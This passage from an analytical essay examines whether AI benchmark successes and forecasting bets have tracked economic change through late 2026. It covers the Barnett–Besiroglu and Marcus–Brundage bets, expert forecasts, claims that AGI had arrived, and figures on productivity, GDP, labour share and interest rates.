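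Code can't replace research judgement. Anthropic selected cases where its researchers later thought they had taken the wrong direction, and found that Claude Mythos would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. Where the researchers thought they had chosen well, it did so only 20% of the time. Both figures are uncertain because AI systems judged which direction was better. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarising METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

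Computing power could become the tightest constraint. Researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to train the final model, so a company with a million automated researchers and the same data centres might leave them waiting for chips. Wiblin infers from Anthropic's documents that the company considers computing power a much more important input than staff. He also reports a researcher's remark that a year of PhD work from a decade ago would now take an afternoon. Better tools did not make the field hundreds of times faster, because the problems had also become harder.

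METR saw no major bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would stop progress over the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it wasn't confident in the conclusion. The public report lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders can't check it. Automated researchers might find ways to learn as much from smaller experiments, in which case computing power would limit progress less.

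The route would not need full generality to be transformative. It fits the part of Karnofsky's definition in which AI does the work of scientists who develop some other world-changing technology. Harm may require even less generality. Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, since someone can damage a whole system by breaking one part. For example, a model that was superhuman only at software could help an attacker disrupt banks even if it couldn't run a bank itself.

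METR warns that the index behind its estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Whether faster AI research would soon produce a replacement for most knowledge workers depends on what today's models lack. If they lack a better way of learning from experience, automated researchers could test thousands of ideas on small models and might find one quickly. If they lack the experience itself, such as years of dealing with customers and seeing which decisions worked, faster research would help much less, because somebody would still have to wait for the results.

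## How well passed tests have tracked economic change

Forecasters have been betting on lists of AI tests for several years. AI systems have now passed enough of these tests that we can check whether the economy changed when they passed.

### A bet the sceptics conceded early

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at over 30%. The researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought that was far too high and replied by offering to bet that no more than one of seven events would happen by a set date.

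| Event | Barnett's later view | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores over 80% in every MMLU subject | Guessing already gives 25% | Unclear |
| A training run uses over 10³⁰ operations, or would cost $1 billion at cloud prices | Existing trends pointed to it | Met or close |
| AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine | Met in 2024 |
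| AI solves over 80% of the competition-level APPS problems at the first attempt | Wrong programs could pass | No widely cited score |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than experts had suggested | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed | Still thought he was right | No public demonstration |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Many people drive further than that | No suitable figures from Tesla |

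Two results were enough to lose the bet. OpenAI's o1 model scored 94.8% on a 500-problem sample of MATH in September 2024, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025. A strict reading of the bet might have required the full MATH test, but using it would hardly have changed the result.

The MMLU condition may be the hardest of the exam conditions to meet, because the test's virology questions contain errors, though some readers of the post expected it to be among the first met. The computing condition was probably met later, if it has been met at all. Fried reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips. At an assumed cloud price of $4 per chip per hour, a run of that size would cost more than $1 billion after about 104 days.

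Two people took the bet. One staked $500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. The other staked $1,500 against their $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2030. Barnett and Besiroglu would come out ahead on average on the second bet if they had more than a 25% chance of winning, and Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose it.

The task they set themselves was also harder than it looks. If the seven events were independent and each had only a 25% chance of happening, there would be a 56% chance of at least two happening.

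Barnett's confidence fell within months. When he drafted the bet, the best published score on MATH was 6.9%, from a small, old model. After a Google model did far better that summer, he downloaded the problems and found that many only required plugging numbers into a formula. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu did so that December. No system had clearly met two of the conditions by either date, but both men paid because they expected to lose.

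One commenter argued that Barnett should now accept the short timeline he had bet against. Barnett disagreed. He had written in 2022 that there was a "huge gap" between doing well on a few benchmarks and reshaping the economy, and he now gave a separate date for each. If AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025. If it meant radically transforming the human condition, his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He put the second date later mainly because he could think of many possible delays, such as regulation and war.

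Losing showed that the pair had misjudged how soon AI would do well on benchmarks, largely because they hadn't looked closely at the questions. It showed much less about the economy. Barnett had chosen benchmarks because people who expected a sudden transformation and people who expected a gradual one agreed that AI would do well on benchmarks first. The terms were therefore fair to both sides, but the result couldn't show which side was right, because both had predicted it.

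### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made a more demanding bet in December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage would normally need to be about 91% confident to expect to break even. But both men have promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of which charity gets his money.

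Marcus and Brundage also limited how a system may pass. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may tailor a system somewhat to each task. As a guide, each task should need no more than $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The judges will decide what is technically feasible within those limits, so a task can count even if nobody has done it. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the result to depend on robot hardware.

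| Task | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow an unseen film, know when to laugh and explain the plot | Little direct evidence |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Little direct evidence |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without made-up facts | Little direct evidence |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Strong on simple games, mixed on longer ones |
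| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Weak results on long legal assignments |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Much longer programs, but not reliably bug-free |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | None |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | None |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little human help | Major results in mathematics, some with human guidance |
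| Turn written proofs into a form a computer can check | Strong |

The first four tasks are meant to be doable by ordinary adults, the next two need an expert, and the last four are at the limit of what people can do. If AI managed the first six, Brundage would still need two of the last four. The proof task now looks within reach. OpenAI used Astra to formalise a long proof that another model had found, although the bet requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different fields. The judges might also accept a mathematical result as a Nobel-calibre discovery. But even if AI succeeded at both of these tasks, failing one of the first six would mean Brundage also needed it to write a prize-worthy book or screenplay.

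The video game task shows how much will depend on the judges, who will have to decide how many failures "almost any" game allows. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it learns simple games quickly. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), describes more mixed results on commercial games. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 112,000 steps over several months to finish *Pokémon Red*, while a newer model finished a similar Pokémon game in about 50 hours. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one, even with software built for the game.

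Soon after Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He called his first reactions to the model very tentative, according to gleem's forum thread, in *On Progress Toward AGI*. He may have been right if he meant that nobody had demonstrated a task to the bet's standard. But the judges have to decide whether someone could have done so for $1 million, which is a more generous test.

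The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several tasks on Marcus and Brundage's list look more like superintelligence than AGI. That seems fair, since hardly any adult could write a Pulitzer-calibre book, and a firm could automate its accounts department with a system that wrote bad screenplays. But Marcus and Brundage meant the list as evidence of generality, and either result would be compatible with ordinary economic growth in 2027.

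### Forecasts of scores and forecasts of effects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects predictions from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, later compared its forecasts and his own with what happened. Most of the figures below come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and the programming forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

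| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
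| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Not large (most forecasters) | Not large |

Forecasters underestimated progress most on mathematics and programming tests. They also underestimated revenue and use at work, but by less, and they were right about GDP and employment. An ordinary economy in 2026 is consistent with the view that tests don't predict economic change, but also with the view of Todd, who had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while. The benchmarks in Barnett's bet can't separate these two views either.

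Forecasters haven't always underestimated test scores. In her predictions for 2025, Cotra was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and much too pessimistic about revenue. She forecast revenue of $17 billion, and the result was $30.5 billion, according to Planned Obsolescence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in the same survey were mostly close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. An older Open Philanthropy analysis of Metaculus forecasts found the more familiar pattern, in which benchmarks progressed faster than expected and economic indicators somewhat slower.

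Forecasts that assume a given pace of AI progress are more informative about the link between tests and growth. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and colleagues asked economists, superforecasters, members of the public and people who work on AI about three scenarios for 2030. According to Klement in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, only AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year even in the fastest scenario, in which AI approaches general ability. Klement suspects the insiders of talking up their own business. The others may have given too little weight to something that has never happened before, and it will be years before anyone knows which group was right.

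Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show the gap on a smaller scale. In January she thought AI would probably be able to organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests by the end of the year, including the invitations, food and cake. By August, models seemed able to do every part of this, but she couldn't find a case of one doing all of it. AI was nowhere near able to organise a wedding. In mathematics, it was far ahead of her forecast. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

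### The Riemann hypothesis arrived 28 years early

In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about 28 years earlier. Alpöge guided the early work, so someone could argue about how much of the credit belongs to the AI, but the forecast was still much too late.

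In October, OpenAI also released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, using about three hours of computing time per problem on average, according to Zvi's *AI #189*. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made a bolder forecast in 2025, which Marcus called "pure fantasy".

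In mathematics, a passed test did predict success at research, which came sooner than almost anyone expected. This is good evidence that benchmark scores can mean something outside the benchmark. But research mathematics is unusually similar to its tests. The problem is already written down, a computer can check the answer, and nobody has to persuade a customer to accept it. The field is also a tiny part of the economy, so even hundreds of solved problems would not show up in GDP for a long time, if ever.

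AI Impacts has also asked researchers when machines will be able to do all human work, and their answers varied greatly with the wording. In its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2116.

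An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap, because AI Impacts told people to consider what would be feasible, not whether employers would use it. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of a list of separate problems, while "every occupation" makes them think of whole jobs, such as surgeon or head teacher, including the parts that nobody lists. Neither date deserves much trust after the mistake about mathematics, but the gap still matters because someone who predicts that AI will soon do every task may not be predicting that it will soon replace every worker.

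### September 2026

OpenAI president Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era on 3 September without tying the claim to a test. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before Astra's launch, he said that either the previous model, Astra itself or the next model would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

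The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) describes Huang's commercial interest in claiming that AGI has arrived. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang's post mentioned the next 400,000 chips. This interest doesn't make Huang wrong, but it is a reason to ask how he defines AGI, which he didn't say. The Next Web thinks Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase about systems generally smarter than humans, which would define AGI but not provide a way to test for it.

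In March, Huang had said that AGI had arrived and offered a definition of it. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he had in mind an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, even if the app soon fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. His definition at least refers to something observable, but one success could be luck. If a million agents each launched an app with a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a hit, about ten would succeed.

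AGI Society tried to supply the missing test by checking Astra against the tests that researchers had proposed over the years, but much of the comparison relied on indirect evidence or none. It could cite only earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. Nobody had tested Astra directly on several other proposed abilities. Astra's existing scores were uneven, with a near-perfect result on FrontierMath but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a text command line.

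After Huang's post, investors seemed to be betting more on which company was ahead than on AGI transforming the economy. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the data-centre company CoreWeave rose 15% on the first trading day after the post, while Nvidia fell 2%. An analyst told Roytburg that the gains went to the companies most dependent on OpenAI.

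### What the economy did

Zvi reports in *AI #190* that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Todd notes that the company was earning about $65 billion a year by September, well above the $38 billion that *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its very fast progress, had forecast for the largest AI company.

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, which equals only about a third of 1% of US GDP, and some of it came from customers abroad. Revenue also doesn't measure how much customers gain from AI. A firm that spends $1 million on AI adds the same amount to AI revenue whether it saves $5 million or nothing.

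Broader productivity figures look much more ordinary. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. This growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years and close to the average since the Second World War. At that rate, output per hour takes about 33 years to double.

That number could include a real benefit from AI. If AI helps with 5.7% of work tasks and saves a quarter of the time on each, it saves about 1.4% of all working time. Spread over three years, that would add roughly half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. This gain would be valuable but hard to separate from other causes of year-to-year changes in productivity. Firms may also be spending time now on reorganising that will bring benefits later.

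The economy as a whole grew faster. On 25 November 2026 the government raised its estimate of third-quarter growth to an annual rate of 4.3%, Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Axios attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the AI build-out, so part of the growth came from building AI rather than using it. Roytburg puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending at around 2% of GDP a year. A new data centre adds to GDP when it is built, whether or not it later proves useful.

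Only an increase in this spending adds to growth. A rise from 1.5% to 2% of GDP in a year adds at most half a percentage point, minus the cost of any imported chips. If spending then stays at 2%, it adds nothing the following year, and if it falls, it reduces growth. Productivity gains last, because a firm that has learned to do the same work in fewer hours keeps the benefit.

So far, companies are spending much more on AI infrastructure than they are earning from AI's users. Nvidia's revenue in one quarter was $96 billion, almost as much as OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning in a year. The boom shows that investors expect AI to be valuable, but they may be wrong. Railway investors in the 19th century often were, even though railways transformed the economy.

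According to Todd, there is no large effect on employment yet. Of the economic figures, labour's share of income looks most like what one would expect if machines were replacing workers. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. The International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

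That could be an early sign of automation, but it could also have other causes. Labour's share was already drifting down long before ChatGPT. Huge profits at chipmakers also raise owners' share, even if no worker loses a job. If AI were the cause, labour's share should fall most in the industries that use AI most, and the same output should take fewer hours of work.

Measured economic change up to December 2026 lags far behind the test results. This gap fits both the view that a few hard-to-automate tasks hold back the rest and the view that firms only need more time. Astra had been on sale for three months by then, and most of the productivity figures describe work that people did with older models.

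### Criteria based on outcomes

Forecasters could avoid this problem by ignoring tests and waiting for the economic effects. For example, a question might resolve when the world economy grows by 20% in a year. Developers can't train a model to pass such a question, and forecasters don't have to argue about harnesses. Growth also reflects adoption, regulation and cost, which tests leave out, and it measures the effects that people who talk about transformative AI care about.

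The main drawback is still the delay. If the world's growth rate doubled every year, from 3% to 6%, 12% and then 24%, the question would resolve only after the 24% year, when the economy would already be 47% larger than at the end of the 3% year. A government that waited for that result before planning for mass unemployment would start too late. A lower threshold would give earlier warning but more false alarms.

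Growth can also jump for other reasons. Ireland's GDP rose by about 25% in 2015, mostly because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there on paper. The world economy can't grow by moving assets between countries, but it can rebound. It grew by more than 6% in 2021 after shrinking by about 3% in the first year of the pandemic. A threshold of 20% would rule out a rebound of that size, but it would also miss some important changes. For example, if AI made surveillance or weapons so powerful that they changed who governs the world, GDP might fall.

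Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, might give an earlier signal. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and firms that expect rapid growth want to borrow more, which both push rates up. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to real rates. If investors expected 10% growth, real rates should be near 10%.

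Real interest rates are nowhere near that level. They have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of the rise to data-centre spending. Roytburg describes a study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. Halperin takes this to mean that new models have tended to disappoint investors.

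Interest rates don't depend on a list of tasks, and they respond within minutes instead of months. But they also respond to inflation, government debt and wars, so a one-point change is weak evidence about AI. They reflect only investors' expectations, which can be as wrong as those of the researchers who expected a Millennium problem to remain unsolved until 2054.
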